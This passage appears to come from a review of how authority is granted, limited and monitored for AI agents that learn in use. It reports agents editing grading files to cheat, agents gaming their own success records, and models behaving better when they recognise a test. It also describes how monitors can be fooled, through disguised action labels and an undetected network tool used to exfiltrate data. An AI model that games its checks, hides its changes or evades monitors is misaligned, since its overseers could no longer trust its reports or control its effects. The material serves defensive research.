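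| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox, approval policy or log | Stop, and require the change to come from outside the agent |

The classes overlap. For example, when advice from a web page ends up in a skill, it changes both the trust context and the control state. A change in any class does not automatically cancel a grant, because the response depends on what the developer put in the envelope.

For an agent that learns, the trust context may be the hardest class to monitor, because the agent can read the same text harmlessly many times before saving it as a rule. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from *activation authority*, a stored item's right to influence later decisions. A harness could use this distinction to let the agent keep a web page as reference material without loading it as an instruction. The monitor would then need to react only when the agent tried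 to turn the page into a rule.

Changes to enforcement are a special case because they can break the theorem's premises. If the agent's ordinary permissions let it edit the approval settings or weaken the monitor, the ceiling no longer guarantees anything. Zhang and Zhang therefore want such changes to require a higher authority than the grant provides. A developer shouldn't include them in the envelope.

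### What simpler rules miss and interrupt

Other rules for when a grant lapses are easier to build. Zhang and Zhang compare several, and the coding agent example illustrates the drawbacks of each.

| Rule | When the developer has to decide again | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One grant per session | Never | Every later version of the agent keeps full authority |
| Approval of every action | At every protected action | The developer gets tired and approves without reading |
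| Hash of the exact state | After any change, even a new note | Harmless learning cancels the grant |
| Hash of the tool list | After any change to the tools | A saved rule, a new phase or a weaker sandbox goes unnoticed |
| Envelope and ceiling | After a kind of change not in the envelope | The monitor may not see the change |

Requiring approval for every action gives the developer the most chances to object. But an approval prompt usually describes the action, not how the agent has changed.

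A hash of the agent's exact state detects any change in what it covers, but if the grant depends on that hash matching, an agent that saves twenty notes a day would lose its grant twenty times a day. Even a matching hash may not be enough, because Zhu and Wang point out that someone can install the same software twice, or restore it after its authorization has ended, and the hash will be identical. They therefore give each installed version its own identity, even if its contents match an earlier one.

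Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, develops the tool-list rule. Each agent carries a certificate with a hash of its complete set of tools, including their versions and permissions. If the current hash differs from the certificate's, the agent loses access until a person or organization authorizes it again. In one of Zhou's examples, an agent certified to write code and run unit tests later acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Zhou's rule stops the agent's access, which ordinary credentials would have let continue. A check in the basic version takes about 97 microseconds, a negligible amount of computing time.

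Zhou deliberately leaves memory out of the hash. Zhou argues that tool definitions seldom change and determine which actions are possible, while memories and conversations change all the time and determine which actions the agent chooses. For those choices, Zhou relies on tamper-evident records and on checks that the agent ran the model it declared.

This avoids many interruptions, but the experiments on misevolution suggest it leaves out too much. Saved strategies alone made Shao and colleagues' coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests, yet a hash of its tool list would not have changed. Records could help explain any resulting harm, but they wouldn't have suspended the agent's permissions before it happened.

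An identical tool list doesn't guarantee identical effects either. For open-source tools, Zhou hashes the source code. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description (the name, version and interface), so it stays the same if a company changes what its tool does without updating that description. Conversely, a harmless new version of an open-source tool changes the hash and cancels the agent's access, even if a sandbox would have contained anything the tool did.

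### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

Shajari approaches the problem through the reasons for trusting the agent in the first place. Suppose a company lets an agent trade shares because the agent passed an evaluation. If the agent then changes, the evaluation report may still be authentic and within its expiry date, yet describe a system that no longer exists. Shajari therefore requires evidence to pass two tests:

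> evidence counts now = it is valid now **and** it applies to the current state

The evidence that counts supports claims about the agent, such as "it executes orders reliably". A policy then turns those claims, along with current conditions, into authority. Shajari writes this as a function:

> authority now = F(ceiling, current state, evidence that counts, supported claims, policy)

The result must stay within the ceiling, which the person or organization responsible for the agent sets separately. The policy can also respond directly to conditions. For example, if an exchange halts trading, the agent can lose permission to place orders regardless of the evidence about its reliability.

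In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent learns from simulated trades. It changes its memory, the way it routes work and its skill for executing orders, so its harness goes from version 17 to version 18. The model, the agent's identity and its credentials at the broker all stay the same. The existing evaluation of order execution is still valid for version 17 but doesn't apply to version 18. If no other evidence shows that version 18 executes orders reliably, the policy might let the agent continue to analyze and simulate trades but require human approval for real ones. After an independent evaluation of version 18, the policy could restore the agent's authority to make real trades without approval.

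A company could respond to such a change in three ways:

- It can cut the agent back to a sandbox or to making recommendations until new evidence arrives.
- It can keep only the permissions whose supporting evidence still applies.
- It can leave the authority alone if the existing evidence explicitly covers the changed agent.

The last option makes the scope of an evaluation important. A report on "harness version 17" stops applying after one edit, while a report on "any version whose test routines run only on this machine" would still apply after many. But evaluators would have to test enough different routines to justify the broader claim.

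Shajari also considers a model trained to imitate an agent that had a more elaborate harness. Suppose the old harness checked every order against a spending limit, and the new model has learned to stay under the limit without that check. The new model may do just as well in tests, but Shajari argues that learned behavior can't replace a protected check that the policy requires. Any evidence that depended on the old combination of model and harness also needs to be reexamined.

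Evidence can pass both of Shajari's tests and still mislead. An agent that recognizes when it is being evaluated may behave better during tests than in real work, so an authentic, current report on the right version could overstate the agent's safety. Shajari acknowledges this and suggests a third test, of how well evidence predicts behavior in use, but hasn't developed it.

### Evidence and permission can fail separately

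Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, gives a simple case that shows why applicable evidence isn't the same as permission. A customer-service workflow refunds $73 and notifies an internal help desk. The company has analyzed what the workflow will do, and its current policy allows refunds of up to $80. Several things might change before the refund goes out:

| Change | Does the old analysis still apply? | May the refund workflow go ahead? |
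|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the dashboard's color theme | Yes | Yes, if the usual checks of authority and budget pass |
| The refund becomes $50 | No, the system has to analyze it again | Probably, if the grant covers the new amount |
| The notification now goes to an outside address | No | Not as it stands, because the grant doesn't cover that address |
| The company lowers the refund limit to $40 | Yes | No |
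| Different software runs the workflow | Perhaps | Only if the original grant allows the replacement |

The lower refund limit leaves the analysis correct but removes the permission. Zhang and Zhang's envelope covers changes like replacing the software, where the effects may be the same but the company agreed to a particular program.

Wang also measured how much work a system saves by reusing the parts of an analysis that still apply instead of checking everything again. With identical inputs, reuse cut the total work by 3.49% in a JavaScript implementation and 1.79% in a Python one. In each language, 5 of the 12 groups of tasks showed no clear difference. These were scripted tasks with quick automatic checks, and for work like that it seems simpler to recheck everything after each change. Reuse should matter more when the evidence comes from a week of testing or an expert's review.

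### Suspending a grant or recalculating authority

Shajari's proposal, like Zhang and Zhang's, sets a ceiling on authority that nothing the agent learns can raise, and lets authority shrink freely below it. Shajari calls Zhang and Zhang's model the closest parallel and doesn't claim the ceiling as a new idea. Qin and colleagues similarly separate learning from authority, with a boundary that changes only when the operator signs a new one.

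Zhang and Zhang treat the grant as either surviving a change or not, so a change outside the envelope stops all protected actions until someone intervenes. Shajari's system instead recalculates the agent's authority after an important change, and has no grant that can lapse as a whole. The agent's authority may stay the same, shrink in one respect or grow back.

If the coding agent's harness switches to another company's model, Zhang and Zhang's monitor suspends the grant and the developer decides what to do. Under Shajari's approach, the evaluation of the old model stops applying. If the company has already evaluated the new model on the same work, the policy may leave the agent's authority unchanged without anyone's approval. If it hasn't, the policy might withdraw permission to edit but keep permission to read.

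Recalculation should cause fewer interruptions than suspension, and it can remove one permission without stopping everything else. But it leaves the decision to whoever wrote the policy. A developer may have chosen the first model because of a contract that keeps the company's code confidential, and an evaluation of how well the second model finds faults is irrelevant to that reason. Suspension is the better response when a change raises a question of consent, while recalculation makes more sense when the change mainly raises doubts about competence.

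A system could first check whether the grant survives and then recalculate how much of it the agent may use. Shajari describes whether a grant survives as a separate decision that complements the recalculation.

Both approaches still require someone to anticipate the changes, which was also the difficulty with the FDA's change plans. Zhang and Zhang's approach requires a list of acceptable kinds of change, and Shajari's requires a record of which evidence depends on which parts of the system. Broad categories help because a category such as "changed test routine" covers routines that nobody has thought of yet. A tight ceiling limits the harm if one of those routines turns out badly.

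### Choosing the limits and noticing the changes

Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the ceiling and leave the choice to product defaults, company policy or the procedures for each task. If the ceiling is too high, the theorem protects very little, and if it is too low, the agent keeps stopping. Noyan's ceilings for whole departments had both problems. A ceiling for a single mission can be much tighter, but someone has to set one for every mission.

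A sequence of acceptable changes can also add up to an unacceptable one. In Zhang and Zhang's example, an agent adds a software package and then edits a configuration file. The envelope allows each step, but together the steps open a connection to the network. Zhang and Zhang call this *compositional drift* and consider it the main problem their model leaves open. Before each protected action, a cautious monitor would estimate everything the agent could now do, instead of relying on the labels alone.

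All of this depends on the monitor detecting changes. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which it doesn't. A coding agent is allowed to read and edit a repository and run tests, and its envelope doesn't include new tools. The harness installs a tool that can use the network and reloads its settings without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests and sends their output to an outside server. The monitor receives a request to run tests, which the grant allows, so it approves the request and data leaves the machine. The agent can repeat this any number of times, even though the monitor applies its rules correctly to the information it has.

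A firewall that blocked all traffic from the test program would prevent the leak even if the monitor never detected the new tool. A ceiling can therefore still hold after an undetected change if the system enforces it where the effects occur. The envelope has no such backup, so if a supplier updates the model without notice and keeps its name, the monitor has no label to compare with the list and the grant continues.

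Shajari's system has the same weakness, since the old authority stays in force until someone or something reports the change. An attacker could also stop the agent from working by repeatedly triggering signs of trouble, so that the system keeps withdrawing the agent's authority. Shajari suggests responding at once to strong signs, such as a failed integrity check, and requiring corroboration for ambiguous ones, but hasn't tested this against an attacker.

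### Four proposed measurements

Zhang and Zhang report no measurements, so it isn't known how often real grants outlive the agents they were meant for. Shajari tested a trading prototype, including a case in which one model replaced another, but did not test an agent that learned while in use.

For a first study, Zhang and Zhang propose replaying tasks with controlled changes to the agent and recording four quantities:

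- **Grant persistence rate:** how often the old grant remains in force after a change.
- **Unauthorized-effect rate after a change:** how often the changed agent causes an effect outside the original set.
- **False invalidation rate:** how often a harmless change suspends the grant.
- **Interaction cost:** how often the user has to authorize the agent again.

Researchers would need to report these measures together, because a single grant for the whole session would have perfect persistence, no false invalidations and no interaction cost simply by never lapsing. Zhang and Zhang would first ask whether the software that enforces permissions in existing products detects changes in the agent at all.

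These four quantities wouldn't fully test the envelope. It is meant to stop a changed agent even when every effect stays within the ceiling, but the unauthorized-effect rate counts only effects outside the original set. An agent that learned to delete inconvenient tests from its private copy would score zero on that measure. To find out whether suspensions prevent this kind of harm, researchers could let each changed agent continue in a sandbox, give the original agent the same missions, and compare how often each one misused its existing permissions. The comparison would also help them identify harmless changes, which they need to do to calculate the false invalidation rate.

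## May good performance widen an agent's authority?

Suppose the coding agent has diagnosed forty failed tests and the developer has found only one mistake. The agent now asks for permission to change shared code, which it has never had. Under mission command, a commander would probably give a subordinate with that record more freedom. Under several security proposals from 2026, a good record could let the agent use more of the permissions the developer had already approved, but it could not add new ones.

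### The case for earned freedom

The argument has four premises:

1. When a developer first authorizes an agent, nobody knows how well it will do this particular work, so the first grant has to be cautious.
2. Supervised work provides evidence of how well the agent does it.
3. An agent that has done one kind of work reliably will probably go on doing so.
4. Tight limits on a reliable agent are wasteful, because people have to wait for approvals or check work that is nearly always right.

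If all four are true, the agent's authority should grow as good evidence accumulates. U.S. Army doctrine similarly ties a subordinate's freedom to competence and risk.

The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), proposes a career ladder for agents, with human job titles:

| Level | What the agent may do | Record needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | None |
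| Junior | Recommend actions, each of which a person must approve | Two weeks as an Intern |
| Senior | Carry out approved types of action, then notify people | Four weeks as a Junior, with over 95% accuracy |
| Principal | Act independently within one domain and refer unusual cases to people | Eight weeks as a Senior, with over 99% accuracy |

An agent also needs security checks, evidence of business value, a record free of critical incidents, and approval from its technical and business owners. The security team must also approve a Senior agent, and a risk committee must approve a Principal. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal. The alliance has since included the ladder in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a paper it released for open peer review in June.

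The alliance gives the example of a healthcare IT team that had a near miss with an overprivileged automated workflow. The team started its next agent as an Intern, then promoted it to Junior, and people approved more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged. This is some evidence that supervised work can reveal competence. But the account ends before the agent acts without approval, so it can't show whether the agent's record predicted what it would do with more freedom.

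In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), the alliance's chief executive, sketches another ladder for discussion, with six levels based on those for self-driving cars. At Level 3, an agent might approve expenses of up to $1,000 and refer larger ones to a person. Higher levels require approval from more senior people and more frequent reviews, from yearly at Level 1 to perhaps weekly at Level 4. An agent might drop automatically from Level 3 to Level 1 if something looks wrong.

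Reavis doesn't make promotion depend on a record of success, and the comparison with cars suggests a reason not to. A car designed to need an attentive driver stays at the same level even after a year without an accident. Reavis also asks whether one agent should have different levels for different actions. If so, a good record in diagnosis wouldn't count toward permission to release software.

### The case for a fixed outer limit

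The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. An outer limit has to hold in the worst case, including when someone is trying to manipulate the agent.
2. A record of success comes mostly from ordinary work, so it reveals little about the worst case.
3. The agent often produces the record or influences it.
4. By the time the agent uses its new authority, it may have learned something that makes the record out of date.

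Zhang and Zhang argue that evidence of competence helps predict whether an agent will use its authority effectively. Such evidence doesn't establish that the agent resists planted instructions, that a new tool stays within the old limits, or that a successor agent deserves the trust its predecessor earned. Qin and colleagues similarly distinguish good conduct, which is evidence about the past, from authorization, which is a claim about what the agent is allowed to do in the future.

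An agent could do well at ordinary work and still be easy to manipulate. Suppose it handles 99.5% of ordinary tasks correctly. One task in a thousand contains a planted instruction, and the agent obeys a fifth of those instructions. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance that it never obeys a planted instruction is 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. It would probably meet the alliance's 99% accuracy requirement, and its record would usually contain no sign of the weakness. Attackers would also have more to gain from manipulating the agent after a promotion, so planted instructions might become more common.

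Adversarial testing could reveal this weakness, but the alliance requires it only for Principals. Senior agents may already process refunds and use credentials without asking first.

A clean incident record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If critical incidents occur independently at a steady rate, eight weeks without one shows, at 95% confidence, only that they average fewer than one every 2.7 weeks. The rate may also change as an agent learns. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, for example, behaved consistently for 60 rounds before it suddenly got much worse.

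Zhang and Zhang cite both ladders as examples of a common approach that expands autonomy after good performance. Their criticism best fits a scheme that raises the limit automatically when an agent's metrics are good. The alliance requires human approval for each promotion, and Reavis ties each level to the seniority of whoever authorizes it. But neither sets a ceiling on a particular agent's authority that promotions cannot raise.

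### When the agent produces the evidence

Suppose the developer promises to let the coding agent push repairs to a shared branch once fifty of its repairs have passed their tests. The agent chooses which faults to work on first and writes some of the tests, so it can reach fifty sooner by picking easy faults and writing undemanding tests. It may learn to do this just because those repairs succeed, without planning to mislead the developer. Zhang and Zhang object that if such a record is the only safeguard, the agent partly controls its own privileges.

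Human reviewers don't fully solve the problem. The alliance judges Junior agents by how often people accept their recommendations, but it lists approval fatigue among the main risks at that level. A tired reviewer who accepts everything gives the agent a perfect score. The company could have someone else recheck a random sample of the recommendations, or occasionally insert a bad one to see whether the reviewer rejects it.

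Zhang and Zhang suggest calculating a limit on how much authority an agent could obtain if it satisfied every condition within its power. In outline, the calculation works like this:

> A₀ = the agent's initial authority
>
> Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ plus every permission under the ceiling whose required evidence the agent could produce using Aₙ

The calculation stops when a step adds no new permissions. Suppose the coding agent starts with permission to read the repository and run tests. Ten successful diagnoses unlock editing and fifty successful repairs unlock pushing, but releasing requires a signature from a colleague who has inspected the agent's work. The agent can produce the diagnoses and repairs by itself but not the signature, so the calculation gives {read, test, edit, push} and excludes "release".

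In a worst-case analysis, the developer should therefore assume the agent can push from the start. Requiring fifty repairs is still useful because an incompetent agent may fail before it completes them. The requirement provides little protection against an agent that has learned to game the count, or one that someone manipulates after it succeeds.

### When the agent recognizes a test

An independent evaluator can choose the tasks and grade the results, so that the agent doesn't assess itself. But an agent may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

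*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), says that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. That is a large extrapolation from two models, and more signs of awareness don't show how much the model changes its behavior when it recognizes a test. Still, these signs make a good test score harder to interpret. In September, OpenAI had added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the related caution that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

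The problem also occurs outside OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. The same model gave no unsafe responses in Liu and colleagues' test of misleading memories, but that score alone doesn't show whether it resisted the memories or noticed the test.

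Evaluation awareness casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones, because an agent may follow a rule only when it recognizes that it is being tested. A failed test is therefore a better reason to reduce an agent's authority than a passed test is to increase it. Hiding tests among ordinary missions would make good results a better basis for increasing authority. For instance, a colleague could put a harmless instruction in an error log and see whether the coding agent follows it.

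Tests may also fail to detect that the agent has changed. Qin and colleagues ran a set of governance tests that couldn't distinguish two frontier models. If a supplier replaced one of these models with the other under the same name, the new model could pass the old one's tests and be credited with the old one's record.

### Three ways to let authority grow

Zhang and Zhang allow an agent's authority to grow with its performance only if the system also sets a fixed ceiling, a bound "that no performance can move". The developer could include pushing to a test branch in the ceiling but leave it out of the agent's initial authority, so that good results could unlock it without a new grant. If the developer wants a worst-case guarantee tighter than the ceiling, at least one condition for expanding authority has to be something the agent can't satisfy by itself, such as an independent evaluation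 or a new human signature.

This arrangement requires few interruptions, but the developer has to decide at the start, when it knows least about the agent, how much authority the agent could ever earn under the grant.

Qin and colleagues propose a "governable individual", a robot or other embodied agent that can learn freely but can't widen its own authority. At deployment, the operator fixes a contract covering the agent's purpose, prohibitions, authority, capabilities, memory structure, permitted bodies and update keys. A hash of this contract serves as the agent's identity, so the identity stays the same when the agent's notes and weights change.

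Each new skill comes with a list of the kinds of effect it needs. If those effects fit the contract, the system admits the skill automatically and logs it. Otherwise, the operator has to sign a change to the contract, which produces a new hash on a public record. A new body or model supplier also requires a signature. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to grip lower because a glass shelf bends. The robot may keep that lesson, but if it generalizes the lesson to "override grip limits when uncertain", it has crossed its boundary, even though the new rule looks like an ordinary memory.

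The signature determines who can widen the agent's authority, but not what that person should know before signing. Qin and colleagues list operator governance as an open problem. Their research system includes these kinds of transition, but its protection depends on correctly identifying each action's effects.

The OAuth draft by McGuinness takes a third approach, in which the permissions approved for a mission can't widen. An agent that needs more has to get approval for a *successor mission*. Suppose the invoice agent has posted adjustments under $500 for three months without a mistake, and the finance team wants to raise the limit to $2,000. The manager might approve a successor because of the good record, but the existing mission's limit would stay at $500.

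A successor mission has its own expiry date, so the extra authority ends unless someone renews it. A contract change under Qin and colleagues' scheme can outlast the task that prompted it, as can a promotion on the alliance's ladder. A successor mission therefore suits a mission-scoped grant better, although people have to give approval more often.

### What it costs to keep asking

If every expansion needs a person's approval, people may start to approve without thinking. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, tries to reduce requests by learning from the user's decisions instead of the agent's performance. It describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does. When the user approves reading one file, ConLeash can offer to extend the approval to the whole folder. Later calls go through if they stay inside the approved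 boundary on all four counts.

The user can also set rules that no later approval overrides, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients". ConLeash tracks sensitive data through changes of form, so a forbidden file stays forbidden after it is compressed. These rules work somewhat like a ceiling on the agent's authority, written by the user as a list of prohibitions.

On 984 artificial sequences of calls, ConLeash let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. The researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure, so these figures mainly measure how consistently its language model classifies calls.

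A more informative test used 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. Of these, 291 crossed a boundary as the researchers defined it. ConLeash detected 278 of the crossings. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model classifies each call as safe or unsafe, stopped 6, and an "Always Allow" setting stopped none. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation, while ConLeash detected that the user's approval covered only the first project.

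As the researchers acknowledge, Auto mode has a different purpose, to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't show which system prevents more harm, but it does show that a model's judgment of safety is a poor substitute for a record of what the user has approved.

These sessions also give a rough idea of the burden on users. They averaged about 29 calls and 6 boundary crossings each. If every crossing led to one question, a perfect version of ConLeash would prompt the user about 6 times per session, compared with 29 if every call needed approval. A developer who ran ten sessions a day would still have to answer about 60 questions. Without caching, classifying the calls at 4.69 seconds each would also add more than two minutes to a session.

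Participants in the user study chose limited permissions more often with ConLeash than with ordinary prompts, but that doesn't show that they chose the right limits. Suppose an agent asks for twenty small expansions of its permissions it doesn't need, and a distracted user has a 10% chance of approving each one. The chance that the user approves at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Rules that no approval can override limit this gradual expansion, if the system interprets them correctly. ConLeash caught 341 of 356 rule-breaking steps in the artificial sequences. It missed some violations of rules such as "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it couldn't distinguish a company's email addresses from outside ones. In the user study, it correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote, and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

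### Who produces the evidence and who moves the limit

The two traditions partly agree. An officer with a good record gains more authority only when a superior decides to grant it. Zhang and Zhang, Qin and colleagues, and McGuinness also let a person grant an agent more authority after it has done well. They disagree with supporters of earned autonomy about whether a rule written in advance may raise the outer limit on an agent's authority when its performance numbers look good, and about how far to trust numbers that the agent helped to produce.

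For the coding agent, the answer could depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Its own record could reasonably be enough to allow more kinds of edits to its private copy, since the developer can discard them. Pushing to a shared branch should require a colleague to test the agent on faults it didn't choose, including some with planted instructions. Releasing software should require the developer to approve a new mission. Before signing it, the developer should look at the failures the colleague found and at what the agent has learned since those tests. If the developer relies only on the success rate the agent reports, the agent controls the evidence.

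## What must a monitor outside the agent check?

Once a developer has decided how much the coding agent may do, an external monitor must enforce that decision. A monitor with the right rules can still fail by misjudging what an action does, accepting an outdated approval, or checking each copy of an agent separately without considering what all the copies can do together.

### What an action really does

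Suppose the agent may change the billing code but not the tests. It proposes an edit to a test file and labels it "fix rounding". A monitor that relies on the label will allow the edit. Qin and colleagues built a monitor that classifies actions by their effects, whatever the agent calls them. Writing to an ordinary source file counts as a code fix, writing to a test file counts as changing the tests, and reading a password file counts as access to secrets.

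One experiment tested a monitor on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had to repair faulty programs. Without the monitor, Mistral tried to edit the file that graded its work in 27% of runs, and Qwen did so in 31%. Each model tried this in all 12 runs of one task, but rarely or never on tasks it could solve honestly. The models cheated too poorly for any of these edits to produce a passing result. With the monitor, no forbidden edit took effect. The monitor didn't get in the way of honest work on one task, where Qwen found the real repair in all 12 runs with it and in 9 of 12 without it.

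An agent might also disguise what an action does. To test for this, Qin and colleagues ran four monitors on the same 32 cases, all of which should have been refused.

| Monitor | What it examines | Cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Name filter | The action's name and stated purpose | 75% |
| Text filter | Forbidden strings in the text of the action | 50% |
| Static path check | The file the action should reach, worked out before it runs | 25% |
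| Runtime tracer | The file the action opens as it runs | 0% |

Qin and colleagues say name filters are a common default in current agent software, so the 75% is the most worrying figure for existing products. It doesn't measure how often ordinary work would get past a name filter, because these cases were deliberately hard.

The 0% result is less conclusive than it looks. Some of the cases had defeated the static monitors before the tracer existed, so its designers knew what it had to catch. Even if the 32 cases had been a random sample, allowing none of them would only show, at 95% confidence, that the tracer wrongly allows fewer than about 9% of such attempts. The comparison also doesn't count harmless actions that a monitor refuses, so a monitor that refused everything would also score 0%.

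Qin and colleagues prove a limit on how often an agent can exceed its ceiling during a run. In words, it is:

> chance of any effect above the ceiling ≤ chance that the monitor misjudges an effect + chance that an action bypasses the monitor + chance that someone forges the approved limits

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on whether the agent has learned good rules or bad ones, but learning can make the monitor's mistakes matter more. If a monitor wrongly allows one forbidden attempt in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent forbidden attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A learning agent's attempts aren't independent, because when a forbidden edit gets through and the task succeeds, the agent may save the method as a skill and use it every time. An error rate measured on a fixed set of cases could therefore be much lower than the monitor's actual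 error rate with an agent that has found a gap.

### Why no monitor can predict every program

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in mathematical logic, shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. So no method can work out what every program will do before it runs, though that would be simpler.

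No checker can always tell whether a program will ever change a test file. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first in a sealed-off simulation and changes a test file if, and only if, the simulation finishes. A checker that could always predict changes to test files could therefore tell whether any program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

For this reason, Qin and colleagues recommend restricting the agent to a fixed set of action types whose effects a tracer can follow, such as "read this file" or "replace these lines in this file". The monitor then has to handle only those action types instead of every possible program. The agent can still learn new methods by combining the permitted actions.

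The restriction makes some work slower. An agent that could have written a ten-line script to rename a variable in 400 files may have to make 400 separate edits. The developer can also easily let arbitrary programs back in by accident. Allowing the action "run the tests" does this, because a test is a program and the agent may have written it. The developer would need to run tests in a sandbox or trace everything the tests do.

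The tracer doesn't have to predict what the rest of a program will do, because it judges only the next step, such as opening a particular file for writing. It can refuse that step, but it can't undo the steps it has already allowed. If a script deletes an old configuration file and the tracer then stops it from writing the new one, the agent has stayed within its limits but the software no longer works. This matters less if the agent works in a private copy that the developer can throw away.

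Some effects appear only when actions combine, as when an agent reads customer records and then emails them. Qin and colleagues treat the flow of protected data to an outside destination as a separate effect, so the operator can forbid it while still allowing the agent to read records and send email. A monitor that only checks each action against a list of permissions can't block the combination. The 32 cases covered changes to grading files, policies and logs, as well as access to secrets, so they don't show how well the tracer would detect a flow like this.

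### When an approval goes out of date

A monitor can judge an action correctly and still let it happen too late. In an example from Shajari, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41 of its authority, and the order goes into a queue. While the order waits, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42.

Suppose the order is for $8,000 and the limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 while the order is queued. If the program that empties the queue treats the order as already approved, it sends $8,000 to the market on behalf of an agent that may now trade only $1,000. The original approval was correct and nobody has edited a policy since, so a system that withdraws approvals only after a policy change would miss the problem.

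In Shajari's design, each approval carries the version number under which the system issued it. Just before the order takes effect, the monitor compares that number with the current one and rejects the order if they differ. The agent may then ask again, and the system reconsiders the order from the beginning under version 42. The system would refuse the $8,000 order but might allow one for $500.

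The number changes only when the agent's authority changes. In one of Shajari's tests, existing approvals stayed valid after a change to a dashboard's color theme. But a single number covers all of an agent's authority, so if the agent loses permission to trade options, its approved orders for shares lapse too. That hardly matters for a coding agent with two or three pending actions, but an agent with thousands of queued orders might have to resubmit them all. Shajari suggests separate numbers for different tasks or resources as a possible extension.

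The version number can also stay the same when an approval should lapse. Suppose the $8,000 order also needs clearance from the compliance department, which withdraws that clearance while the order is in the queue. The agent's limit is still $10,000, so its authority hasn't changed and the version number stays the same. Shajari proposes a second number that changes when the conditions behind individual approvals change, but the prototype doesn't include it.

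### What the trading prototype tested

Shajari built the prototype on an open-source trading project and connected it to a simulated broker. In the main test of stale approvals, the system approved an action under version 1. A change then made the evidence behind the agent's authority inapplicable, so its authority shrank and the version number rose to 2. The local gateway then rejected the old approval without contacting the broker. In a comparison run where the change was irrelevant, the action went ahead.

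In a related test, the agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 during a market disruption, and the agent lost permission to trade live. When the market returned to familiar conditions, the agent regained its authority under version 3 rather than version 1, so an approval from before the disruption would stay invalid even though the agent had its old limit back.

These tests show that the comparison works in a simple case. They didn't include the queue from the example, because the tests sent the stale approval straight to the gateway, and they didn't include a real broker. They also didn't cover the hardest case, a change in authority just after the gateway's check. The gateway may confirm that version 41 is current and send the order, and authority may then shrink ten milliseconds later, before the broker accepts the order.

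How much of this gap remains depends on where the system compares the versions:

| When the system compares versions | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| When it first approves the order | Authority may change while the order waits |
| Just before it contacts the broker | Authority may change before the broker accepts the order |
| As the broker accepts the order | The broker has to support the check, and its own rules determine how well it works |
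| In the same database transaction as the change itself | The protection doesn't reach systems outside that database |

If the broker won't cooperate, the agent's owner can make the gap very short but can't close it. Canceling the order afterward may limit the damage, but by then the broker may have carried it out. A developer who runs the code server has an easier job, because the server can compare versions in the same step that accepts a change.

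A company with several monitors may let each keep a local copy of the current version number. If a copy can be five seconds old, a withdrawn approval may keep working for five seconds. That is much shorter than the five minutes in the OAuth draft's example, but it is a long time in automated trading. When a monitor can't confirm that its copy is recent enough, Shajari has it refuse the action or request a new decision. In a separate speed test, comparing version numbers took about 0.08 microseconds on average, excluding the network delay of fetching the current number.

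### Two copies and one budget

Zhu and Wang (October 2026) describe an agent that may spend 100 units and run only one copy of itself at a time. It makes two modified versions of itself. Both changes are harmless and of a kind the grant allows, so the system gives each version the original's authority. Together they can spend 200 units and run at the same time. If each splits again, the four agents can spend 400.

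Each check in this example is correct on its own. Attenuation doesn't help, because neither copy receives more permissions than the original held. The non-amplification theorem doesn't help either, because it limits which effects an agent can cause, not how many agents can cause them. Copies can also divide permissions dangerously, since one may keep access to sensitive data while the other keeps the ability to contact outsiders, and the two can cooperate.

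Zhu and Wang keep the totals in a ledger that the agents can't edit. It records the original grant, what each version has spent, and which versions are active. In outline, it enforces this rule:

> spending by all versions so far + unspent budgets of the active versions ≤ the original grant

If the original has spent 25 of its 100 units when it splits, its successors have to share the remaining 75. They might receive 45 and 30, for a total of 25 + 45 + 30 = 100. If the successor with 45 spends 20 and then splits, its own successors share 25. The original loses its authority as soon as its successors become active. Otherwise, it could keep spending the same 75 units.

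Permissions without a number attached need a different rule. In the prototype, only one active version at a time can hold a given permission. This prevents duplication, but it also stops two copies of the coding agent from both reading the same repository. The theory is more flexible because it allows for counting how many versions hold each permission. A developer could then allow ten copies to read the repository but only one to release software.

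The design also requires a single version of the agent to have permission for an entire effect, such as "send customer records to an outside address". Two versions can't produce that effect by combining one's permission to read with the other's permission to send.

### Replacing, revoking and restoring an agent

Even a simple replacement can go wrong if the system crashes partway through. If it has activated the new version but not yet retired the old one, both can spend. If it retired the old version first, neither can work. Zhu and Wang make both changes in one *atomic* transaction, so either both happen or neither does. During the preparations, the ledger also freezes the old version's unspent budget, so that the old version can't spend what is reserved for the new one.

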